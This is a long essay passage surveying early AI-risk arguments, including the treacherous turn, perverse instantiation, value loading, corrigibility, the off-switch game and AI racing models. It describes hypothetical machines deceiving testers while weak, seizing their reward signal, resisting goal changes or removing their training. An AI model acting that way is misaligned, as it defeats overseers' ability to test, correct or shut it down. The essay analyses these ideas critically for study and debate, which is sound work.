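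Bostrom argued that testing a machine might not reveal that it has the wrong goal. In what he called the *treacherous turn*, such a machine behaves well while it is weak, because bad behavior would lead people to shut it down or change its goal. Once it is strong enough to withstand them, it stops pretending. Soares (2015) made the same point about tests in *The Value Learning Problem*. A system that knows its operators are watching and would disapprove of its preferences may pass every test because that is the only way out of the testing environment.

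Suppose a team thinks there is an even chance that its machine has a good goal, and the machine then passes a thousand tests. If a machine with a bad goal would also have passed them all, the results are equally likely either way, so the chance is still even. This is the book's strongest support for the idea that care is not enough, because a patient company would learn no more from these tests than a hasty one.

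But Danaher thought that the assumptions behind the treacherous turn carried "significant epistemic costs". If good behavior is no evidence of safety, it is hard to say what observation could reassure someone who fears the machine. The arithmetic also depends on the machine already being a competent deceiver when testing starts. Earlier versions may be too weak to deceive or may do it clumsily, so a team can learn something by testing them. How much it learns depends on how gradually the machine improves and whether the team takes the time to look.

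### "Make us happy"

Bostrom used the term *perverse instantiation* for the King Midas problem in a superintelligence, where the machine satisfies the terms of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. *Superintelligence* goes through a series of goals, and the programmer tries to repair each one after seeing how it fails. The table follows the accounts in the book and in Danaher's essay.

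| Final goal | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyzes human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles |
| Make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles | Stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles |
| Make us happy | Implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers and leaves them on |
| Maximize your own future reward signal | Seizes the signal, sets it to its maximum and takes resources to keep it there |

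People who hear "make us smile" think of jokes because they filter out strange options before considering them. A machine without those filters would compare telling jokes with paralyzing people's faces into smiles, and find paralysis more efficient. It may predict that its programmers would be horrified, but it would use its knowledge of what they meant mainly to work out what to pretend.

Soares, who worked at MIRI, explained that the patches keep failing because the machine is still searching for the highest score. When a patch blocks one way to get a high score, the machine uses the nearest one that remains. His example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognize happy faces and voices, then have a more intelligent system produce as many as possible. The easiest way to do this is to manufacture huge numbers of tiny animatronic figures that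 look happy. If the programmers require real humans, the machine can drug people. If they forbid drugs, it can manipulate people's pleasure centers directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares also gave a real, harmless example. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported on an algorithm that they had set to evolve an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The researchers had not considered that the circuit could use radio reception. This is good evidence that a search can find solutions its designers never thought of, but it isn't evidence about whether a system would resist correction, because the algorithm had no representation of its designers.

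Bostrom argued that a machine asked for exactly a million paperclips might not stop after making them, because a sensible machine would never be completely certain it had made a million. It would go on counting, checking and building better instruments, since each check slightly raises the probability of success and nothing in its goal penalizes checking. He called the resulting buildup *infrastructure profusion*. Telling the machine to stop at 95 percent certainty doesn't guarantee that it will reach 95 percent by modest means. Danaher wrote that he didn't know what to make of all this. The worry depends on the machine having no penalty for checking, as Bostrom had said in 2012 about an agent that wants 32 paperclips. If the goal penalized the machine for the matter and energy it used, it would stop at some point. But somebody has to decide what to penalize, and may leave something out.

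### A value for every possible world

Bostrom concluded that people cannot rely forever on boxes, tripwires and off switches, and that at some point the machine itself must have the right goals. He called the task of giving it human values as its final goals the value-loading problem.

A standard way to describe a goal is a utility function U, which gives each possible world w a number for how good it is. For each available action a, the machine works out how likely each world would be, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

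EU(a) = sum over all w of P(w given a) × U(w)

According to *Superintelligence*, it is impossible to define U in the simplest way, by listing every world with its value. Even if a world consisted of only 300 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2^300 worlds to rate. That is about 2 followed by 90 zeros, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The programmer therefore has to write a rule and define its terms. Bostrom's example was happiness. Defining it as enjoyment of the potential in human nature only replaces one undefined word with several. A definition that a computer can use has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. As Bostrom wrote, "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives". He expected the same trouble with justice, freedom or democracy.

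The programmer also has to get the timing right. *Superintelligence 20*, another post from the reading group, quotes the book on why this is hard. While the machine is unintelligent, it may be unable to represent any value that means something to humans, but by the time it is superintelligent, it may resist having its goals changed. According to the post, engineers can't just leave the machine off until it is clever enough, because it probably has to interact with the world for a while to learn the concepts, and it needs some goal to act on in the meantime.

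This dilemma affects most of the methods the book considers. Reinforcement learning trains a machine with a reward signal, but a clever enough machine may take over the signal, as in the last row of the table. Motivational scaffolding gives the machine simple temporary goals and replaces them once it understands better ones, but the machine has a reason to defend the temporary goals because of instrumental convergence. Bostrom also considers artificial selection, which would try to repeat the way evolution produced human values, and a machine that builds up values from experience, as children seem to.

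Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that Bostrom had made the problem look much harder than it is. In the review that the reading group quotes, Davis pointed out that computer vision must also be reduced to operations on memory registers, yet Bostrom assumed that AI would master vision. Davis also argued that a machine able to manipulate societies would have to understand what people consider moral. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who had already died, so that the machine couldn't manipulate them, and ordering it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

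Davis was right that nobody needs to write a definition by hand if machines can learn concepts. The proposal explains less well how the order becomes the machine's goal. It requires "an AI with a very powerful understanding", and Bostrom asked whether anyone could still change such an AI's goal. One reader in the group objected that if the order identifies the dead by their biographies, the machine could rewrite the biographies. The disagreement depends on whether a machine understands human morality before it becomes too powerful to correct, a question that language models later reopened.

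### Ninety percent of the value

Yudkowsky denied that a slightly wrong definition of happiness could still produce a fairly good world. He held that human values are complex, because no simple principle generates them all, and fragile, because leaving out one of them can destroy nearly all the value of the future. In a passage that Danaher quotes, he compared a goal system that is 90 percent right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct. Dialing it doesn't connect you to someone who is 90 percent similar to the person you wanted. As an example, he described a species that shares nearly all human values but is much less prone to boredom, and so might spend most of its computing power replaying one ideal experience with slightly different pixels.

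Whether values are fragile in this sense depends on how they combine. Suppose that a good future needs ten things, each scored from 0 to 1, and a machine secures nine completely and the tenth not at all. The future's value is 0.9 if it is the average of the ten scores, but 0 if it is their product. The town's water was essential in the way a factor in a product is, because without it the rest was worth nothing. Freedom and consciousness are plausibly essential in the same way, but many other things people enjoy probably aren't, so the loss from leaving one value off the list could range from slight to total.

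In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from the institute that Yudkowsky founded, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tested the idea on moral theories by imagining a Golem Genie, which is unstoppably powerful and follows instructions precisely. In fifty years it will return to collect a set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. If told to maximize pleasure, the genie fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If told to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that is easier than building them a utopia. Rules such as "do not harm humans" also fail, because someone has to define "harm" and "humans".

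They added evidence from psychology that people don't know their own values well. In a 2005 experiment, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had chosen a solemn face. The experiment is good evidence that asking people what they want is an unreliable way to find out. It is weaker evidence that their values are complicated, since people can also be wrong about simple things.

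The reading group recorded the doubts of the philosopher Toby Ord, who thought its members were too sure that human values are complex. He thought this claim was closely tied to denying objective moral truths, a position relatively unpopular among academic philosophers. Participants answered that human beings are complicated, so what is good for them might be too, even if morality is objective. Bostrom's argument requires only that human values be too complicated for programmers to write down without a serious mistake.

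### Learning what to value

Nobody can write down a rule for recognizing cats either, so engineers train systems on pictures instead. Several researchers proposed having systems learn values in a similar way.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a design that Bostrom took up in *Superintelligence*. As Petersen (2016) describes it in *Superintelligence as superethical*, the machine estimates how likely each of many candidate utility functions is to be the right one, given its information about the world. It then acts on their weighted average rather than on a fixed utility function.

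An invented case shows how this protects people. Suppose the machine assigns a 90 percent probability to the goal of maximizing smiles and 10 percent to maximizing happiness. Telling jokes scores 6 under either goal. Paralyzing faces scores 10 for smiles and −100 for happiness, so its expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The machine therefore tells jokes, even though it puts most of its confidence in the wrong goal. But if happiness isn't among the candidate goals, the machine paralyzes faces, because that scores 10 and jokes score only 6. The result also depends on how somebody chooses to measure smiles and happiness on a common scale.

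Dewey's design needs a criterion for what counts as evidence for one utility function over another. Petersen says it is a mystery how anyone could specify that criterion, and quotes Bostrom calling the approach "wildly computationally intractable". *Superintelligence 21*, the reading group's post on this part of the book, proposed research topics based on these gaps, such as which value functions the machine should start with and what should count as evidence about them.

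Soares looked at training on labeled examples of good and bad outcomes, and found several problems that nobody had solved:

- **The machine may remove the training system.** If it currently rates a world full of cheerful animatronic figures highly, and predicts that more training would change this rating, it has a reason to stop the training. Soares wanted machines that don't resist correction, a property called *corrigibility*, but knew of no complete proposal for one.
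- **Its picture of the world may change.** Programmers who want diamonds might define them as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the machine later adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find no "atoms" in its model and lose track of its goal.
- **It may learn the wrong lesson.** In an old story, an army trained a network to spot tanks in a forest, and it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Muehlhauser and Helm put the tanks in the sunny photographs and Soares puts them in the cloudy ones, so the story may owe something to retelling, and Soares calls it a parable. A system that has seen only real happy people could make the same kind of mistake about animatronic ones.
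- **It may not know what to ask.** A machine that checks with its operators could spend weeks asking whether they care about wind patterns before it asks whether happy people need to have brains.

A machine could instead build a model of its operator and try to do what the operator intends. This is close to what Pinker expected a clever machine to do. Soares found that this approach gives the machine an incentive to change the operator into someone whose wishes are easier to satisfy. Forbidding the machine to influence the operator doesn't work, because every question it asks influences the operator a little.

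In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studied the related danger that a machine still learning its values will manipulate the process that selects them. He found a full solution for machines that assign probabilities to possible utility functions in a particular way, but nobody yet knew how to build general agents with the required features.

### What humanity would want

A machine that learns what people want now might preserve their mistakes. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that the first self-improving AI should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The machine would act where these improved wishes agree. The proposal was an attempt to build Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity, without making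 the machine keep the morality of one period.

Muehlhauser and Helm favored theories of this kind but asked which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to extrapolate, how far different people's values would converge, and whether a machine could run the process without causing unacceptable harm. They assigned the work to neuroscientists, philosophers, mathematicians, economists and AI researchers. Soares added that a superintelligence searching for the moral arguments people would find most convincing may find arguments that are extremely convincing but wrong, and the people who hear them would be unable to tell.

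By December 2014, Bostrom had conceded in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* that extrapolated volition may be "very difficult to implement" and recommended looking for less ideal solutions that might be easier.

Choosing whose values to extrapolate is partly a question of who holds power. Soares warned that controllable superintelligence could put humanity's future "into the hands of a shockingly tiny group of people", and called this a moral hazard. Better value learning would make the machine more obedient to that group without making the group any larger. By its own account, Soares's paper touched on this problem only briefly.

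### A game with a shared goal

Russell's group at Berkeley tried to build the uncertainty into how a person and a machine interact. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot has to work this out from what the human does.

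In their example, which also involves office supplies, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot doesn't know. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, meaning the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take this as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more staples, for a total value of 46.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. The person does better by teaching the robot than by just acting on the preference, and a robot that expects to be taught learns more from what it sees.

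The same four researchers showed in *The Off-Switch Game* how uncertainty can also remove the chess robot's reason to protect its plug. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the person stops only bad plans, so the robot does best by leaving the switch alone.

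This answers Omohundro directly, but it relies on the person's judgment. If the person makes the wrong decision 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as going ahead. The benefit also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. For a robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan, going ahead has an expected value of 9.8, while consulting someone who is wrong 5 percent of the time has an expected value of only 9.4. Such a robot is safe if its confidence is justified, which depends on whether its designers gave it the right assumptions about how human behavior reveals human wishes. The basic game also has just one person with one goal. Real people are forgetful and inconsistent, and there are billions of them with conflicting goals, so extending the game to them is again a job for researchers.

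### Would a superintelligence work out ethics for itself?

This work may be necessary even if a superintelligence could discover the right values by reasoning, because Bostrom argues that it might know what is right without being moved to do it. *The Superintelligent Will* grants, for the sake of argument, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully grasps them is motivated to act on them. Even then, a machine could plan well enough to be dangerous and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts fully.

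Petersen tried to show that Bostrom's own premises lead to the opposite conclusion. The argument begins with the instruction "maximize paperclips," which doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper. Since nobody can program in all the answers, the machine must learn its final goal. Petersen argued that it would do this by looking for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs about the world.

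A coherent agent has to take its future selves into account, since they will carry out its plans. But software can be copied, split and merged, so there is no sharp distinction between a future self and a separate successor. Petersen then applied this reasoning to the machine's past. Its designers had purposes that led to its own, so it should treat the designers as earlier parts of the same thread and work out why they wanted paperclips. Their purposes are in turn bound up with other people's. Petersen suggested that a machine that tries to reconcile everybody's goals to settle its own is already reasoning ethically.

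Petersen's step backward from the machine to its designers is the hardest to accept. A machine has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they can advance or frustrate its goal, but that reason doesn't apply to what its designers wanted once they can no longer affect it. As a human parallel, Soares noted that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and don't conclude that contraception is wrong. Petersen would need to show that coherence requires a machine to adopt its designers' purposes, not just understand where its goal came from.

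Petersen also conceded that the argument doesn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to need no learning, such as making as many objects as possible of one exact alloy, shape and size. If a goal like that can drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He thought this was high enough to affect how much money should go to AI safety, since some of that money would otherwise go to people who are starving now. But he agreed with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully and study what it means for a machine to have goals.

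## What part did companies, governments and races play in the early account?

Several early writers on AI danger had views about states and companies, although the arguments about loading values into a machine concern one team and the machine it builds. Bostrom, for example, co-wrote a mathematical model of an AI race the year before *Superintelligence* came out. These writers mostly treated rivalry as something that makes an existing technical danger worse, but in some of their texts little of the danger would remain without the rivalry.

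### A race between states

By 2009, people were already arguing about whether to regulate AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, described the dispute in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009). According to Shulman, several authors wanted rules to slow AI down so that people would have time to make intelligent machines safe. Proponents of the singularity replied that such rules would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another, and some pointed to failures to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman asked how far the nuclear comparison holds.

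Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave a fuller answer in the outline of a later paper. They were thinking mainly of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and research speeds up enormously. A state that falls slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, and Britain followed three years later. But in an intelligence explosion, a state only a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. States that feared or wanted this outcome would have strong reasons to hurry.

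Nuclear weapons endanger the world mainly when used, but an AI of this kind could cause a catastrophe during development. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but calculated that this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought that history offers little evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a larger disaster.

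They accepted Omohundro's argument about drives, and they expected that many systems could seem benevolent in safety tests while they were weak. But they thought it "very probable" that people could avoid these dangers given abundant time and a careful, centralized effort, because they could abandon any approach that looked too risky. An arms race might not allow such an effort. Extra computing power, for example, would let a state run its AI faster or in many more copies, which would speed up progress and make detailed human supervision impossible. The winner would keep most of the benefits, while an accident would threaten everyone. The states least careful about the risk would be the most likely to take the lead. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is the same whoever builds the machine.

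Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. Bombs require rare materials and large specialized equipment, whereas AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout every participating country. Sanctions might come too late, since a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion could withstand them. An outright ban would also mean giving up enormous economic and medical benefits, and they thought only strong evidence of a high near-term risk would justify one. Shulman's institute, by then called MIRI, eventually drafted such a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

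The 2011 outline barely mentions companies. One reader asked in the comments whether a corporate arms race also deserved consideration, and suggested that "big blue" (IBM) might destroy humanity.

### Reasons to keep quiet

At least one writer worried that discussing an AI arms race might help start one. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a 2013 post on Less Wrong, Brian Tomasik predicted that governments would probably build general AI first, since the US military would eventually confiscate a promising project from Google or Goldman Sachs. Tomasik wanted research on arms control and how to verify it. But a friend had pointed out that governments might take the idea seriously and begin racing earlier, which would leave less time for work on Friendly AI. Before publishing the post, Tomasik had two private conversations about whether to publish it.

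The post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether their government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. They generally agreed that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. In a reply to the post, James Miller quoted scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*. In one, an American president learns that China is about to switch on an AI with a 20 percent chance of extinguishing mankind, and orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs. The president wants to eliminate the rival so that the American team can spend a decade making its own AI safe.

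If others shared Tomasik's worry, published writing from these years may understate how much its authors thought about states, though one post is thin evidence for that. In the same post, Tomasik took the race seriously but suspected that "more direct MIRI-type research" was a better use of money than work on international cooperation.

### How the racing model works

The 2011 outline promised a model of the race, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, provided one. A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Three quantities describe them:

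- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions that a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ reflects how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

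Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If both teams have chosen the same safety level s and one lowers its level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s to it, so its expected payoff rises by εs. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now ε higher, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when s = 1/2. Both teams therefore choose a safety level that leaves an even chance of disaster, although neither wants a disaster.

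With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so its expected loss from its own carelessness falls to ε/5 and safety drops to 1/5. In general, s = µ/(en), capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1 under three states of knowledge, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
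|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility raise the risk here. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind.

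Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk of disaster. If skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. They summed up this advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and thought their model might be useful in regulating AI.

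The model also assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by working more slowly. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety (s = 1) and never cause a disaster, so all the danger in the model comes from competition. Bostrom argued that a team might fail at value loading however long it took, but the model leaves out that possibility.

A small change lets the model include research. Suppose that better methods halve the amount that safety takes off a team's score, so that the score is c − s/2. In the first case above, lowering s by ε now adds only ε/2 to the chance of winning, which isn't worth the extra risk at any level of safety below 1. Both teams therefore choose total safety, and the danger disappears. Halving their enmity has the same effect, as the third row of the table shows. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer research to diplomacy. That choice depends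 on which is easier to achieve, which the model doesn't cover.

### Collaboration in Superintelligence

*Superintelligence* describes races similarly. According to the reading group's post *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom argued that when several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning. Collaboration would make the projects safer, slow them down and help them share ideas about safety. It would also reduce the damage from conflict and spread the benefits more fairly. Bostrom thought rivals might find it easier to share than they expect, because a group with vast resources gains little from more. That could change if resources could buy something people never tire of, such as extra years of life.

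An international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world to keep its work secure, which Bostrom admitted was close to infeasible. Rivals would do best to start cooperating early, while nobody knows who will be ahead, but at that stage few people think the project matters. For the time being, he proposed the *common good principle*, that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely shared ethical ideals.

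This principle is about how whoever builds the machine should behave, so Bostrom must have thought their conduct mattered. But it provides no inspectors or penalties to enforce it. One member of the reading group expected everyone to support it until somebody gained an advantage.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments the post includes, objected that arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy and that AI was already in one. He wanted research on how markets and national security interact, instead of a single model of rival teams. More than a decade later, Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

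Brundage also doubted that safety always slows a team down. Precautions could improve a team's position, because customers might reward careful companies and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. One reader replied that strategists should concentrate on the cases where incentives discourage safety, because that is where their efforts make a difference. That is a fair reason to study those cases, but it doesn't show that they are common.

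### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

In December 2015 a group that included Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI and promised to make its work freely available. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". The blogger Scott Alexander thought Dr. Evil was the wrong person to fear. He wrote in *Should AI Be Open?* that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean somebody could control one.

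Alexander proposed a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test one until confident in it. Dr. Amoral doesn't want to hurt anyone and just wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests saves years, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Publishing the designs makes this worse, because the most careless person in the world can then use whatever Dr. Good has discovered. Alexander compared it to sending every household instructions for building a bomb from car parts, when a small mistake in building it would blow up the hemisphere.

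In Deborah Stone's terms this is still an inadvertent story, because Dr. Amoral acts on purpose but doesn't intend the result. It still has a culprit, though, since the outcome depends on which of the two doctors finishes first, and their machines differ because only one doctor was careful.

Alexander had some confidence that government could handle ordinary abuses. If a company monopolized AI, the government could break it up, and if people used AI to exploit others, it could pass "a complicated regulation against that". But he did not suggest a rule to stop Dr. Amoral from skipping the tests. The hope, he wrote, had always been that the smartest researchers would see what was at stake and join Dr. Good. By the end of the essay he doubted this, because people in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up faster than anyone had expected. He feared that humanity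 would "blunder our way into extinction because cooperation problems are too hard for us".

### Corporations as runaway optimizers

Other writers focused on powerful people and institutions. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for limits on dangerous research in 2000. In the 2014 essay that discussed killer drones, Lanier also complained more broadly that the idea of AI as a new kind of being works like a religion that enriches its priests. His example was automatic translation, which matched new text against examples from millions of human translators. The translators had to keep supplying new examples as language changed, and the companies didn't pay them for it. Lanier argued that people overlook the translators when they credit the result to an AI, and he compared them to laborers who build a pyramid for a god but are really serving an elite.

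This was an early form of the charge that talk about dangerous AI benefits the industry. Lanier didn't accuse anybody of bad motives, though. He liked the people who had grown rich this way and thought he was probably one of them. His point about translators is a strong argument about who gets paid, but it doesn't bear on whether anyone could control a much more capable machine, a question he regarded as speculative.

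The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the early account to criticize the people who believed it. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Musk's example of an AI whose only task is to pick strawberries. As it improves itself, it destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang noticed that a technology company behaves much the same way when it pursues growth and ignores the damage. He argued that machines without remorse or insight already exist, and "we just call them corporations". He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had imagined "a devil in their own image", a phrase that Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017) highlighted.

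This may well explain why executives find the story believable, but it isn't evidence that the story is false. Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power plants will never exist. He accepted that capitalism and a runaway AI share a mechanism, and argued that this makes the AI easier to believe in.

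The shared mechanism is the one in Russell's sentence about k of n variables. A company that maximizes profit will pollute the river beside its factory if that saves money, because its objective leaves the river out. A corporation is then a case of goal misspecification, so someone who holds the early diagnosis can claim Chiang's essay as support. Bostrom had already explained in 2003 that he didn't count corporations as superintelligences because their parts are too loosely connected to form a single intellect and they do many things worse than one person can. Unlike the parts of a paperclip machine, a corporation's staff can also refuse orders or go to the police.

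But accepting this reply means conceding a lot. Societies usually deal with a polluting company by taxing the pollution or making the company pay for the damage, without first working out a complete theory of human values. If dumping waste saves a factory 5 million a year and does 8 million of harm, a charge of 8 million makes dumping a loss, and the company stops even if it cares no more about the river than before. So if a corporation is a misspecified optimizer, law can sometimes remedy misspecification.

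A legislature that adds such charges as the damage appears is acting roughly like the person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model who revises a robot's objective. It works under the same two conditions, which are that the company does its damage slowly compared with the pace of lawmaking and that it can't block the revision. Companies often do block revisions by lobbying. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to fail both conditions, and anyone who agrees can still argue that laws aimed at the finished machine would come too late. That argument doesn't apply to laws aimed at the company before it builds the machine.

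The comparison also applies to the careful builder. If companies build the most capable AI systems, the people writing the machine's objective work for an organization whose own objective is incomplete, and that will influence what they leave out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the website's designer valued the community's well-being but left it out because it was hard to measure. A company that earns its money from advertising might leave it out even if it were easy to measure. Better methods of specifying goals would help that company build the machine it wanted, but wouldn't give it a reason to include the community's well-being.

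## How did early writers get from this diagnosis to funding research?

A government that believed the argument about misspecified goals could forbid anyone to build the machine. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems proposed something like this in *Wired* magazine in 2000, out of concern about robotics, genetics and nanotechnology. According to a press report on the website of the US-based Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, Joy wrote that the "only realistic alternative" was relinquishment, by which he meant holding back technologies that pose too great a danger and restricting research into some subjects. He cited as a precedent the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons. He thought that verifying such limits would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

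Other writers on future technology replied that this was unworkable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *Promise + Peril* (2000) that the developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to transform human life, called global relinquishment "obviously unrealistic" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*.

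Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) answered Joy on behalf of the Singularity Institute in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that AI could cause human extinction without any malice, but pointed out that an AI smarter than humans could also help eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. They thought these benefits and the competitive advantages of having AI would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. They wrote that the institute had therefore mainly promoted the development of Friendly AI.

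That "thus" is the step from the diagnosis to research, and neither reason for it depends on how hard goals are to specify. Both are mainly reasons against a permanent worldwide ban. A twenty-year delay would postpone the cures rather than prevent them, although many people would die waiting. Even without a treaty, a country could make its own companies run longer trials, though it might fall behind other countries. The 2010 paper doesn't consider these smaller measures.

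Yudkowsky and colleagues also expected little warning. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight. By the time that insight came, there might be more than enough computers to run many fast copies of the resulting AI. The first AI able to do AI research might then reach superintelligence before "researchers and policy-makers" could develop adequate safety measures. This is a reason to start early, on drafting laws as much as on technical work.

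They described their institute as too small to do all the necessary research, so it aimed to "seed" programs whose benefits would compound over time. One program studied AI designs that keep stable goals while modifying themselves. Others covered brain emulation, models of AI risk and political questions, such as how to improve institutions and how countries could cooperate to avoid an arms race.

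### A few people, most people or everyone

Yudkowsky (2008) had already given a fuller version of this reasoning in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. The chapter sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A *local* strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place to complete a particular task. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's legislature or the United Nations, to act in a certain way. A *unanimous* strategy needs everybody to cooperate, so a single person or small group can defeat it.

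An invented example shows why Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable. Suppose that 100 laboratories could build a dangerous machine, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of keeping a promise not to. The chance that all of them keep it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Suppose also that ten teams each have an independent 5 percent chance of discovering how to build a safe machine. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The research is slightly more likely to succeed than the promise, even though any one laboratory is far more likely to keep its word than any one team is to make the discovery.

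But the local strategy also depends on what other builders do. A team that knows how to build a safe machine still has to build it before anyone builds a dangerous one, or persuade the leading laboratory to adopt its method. If the team has a one in four chance of doing either, the 40 percent falls to 10 percent.

Yudkowsky thought changing world politics was possible but that "it is still vastly easier to obtain a hundred million dollars of funding". He warned that political movements take decades, and that history books mostly cover the few that had an impact. He advised people not to bother with a majoritarian strategy unless they were willing to devote their entire lives to it.

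He left open the possibility that laws could sometimes help. He thought the right strategy depends on what AI turns out to be like, which people cannot choose any more than they can choose the speed of light. The table lists the chapter's four cases.

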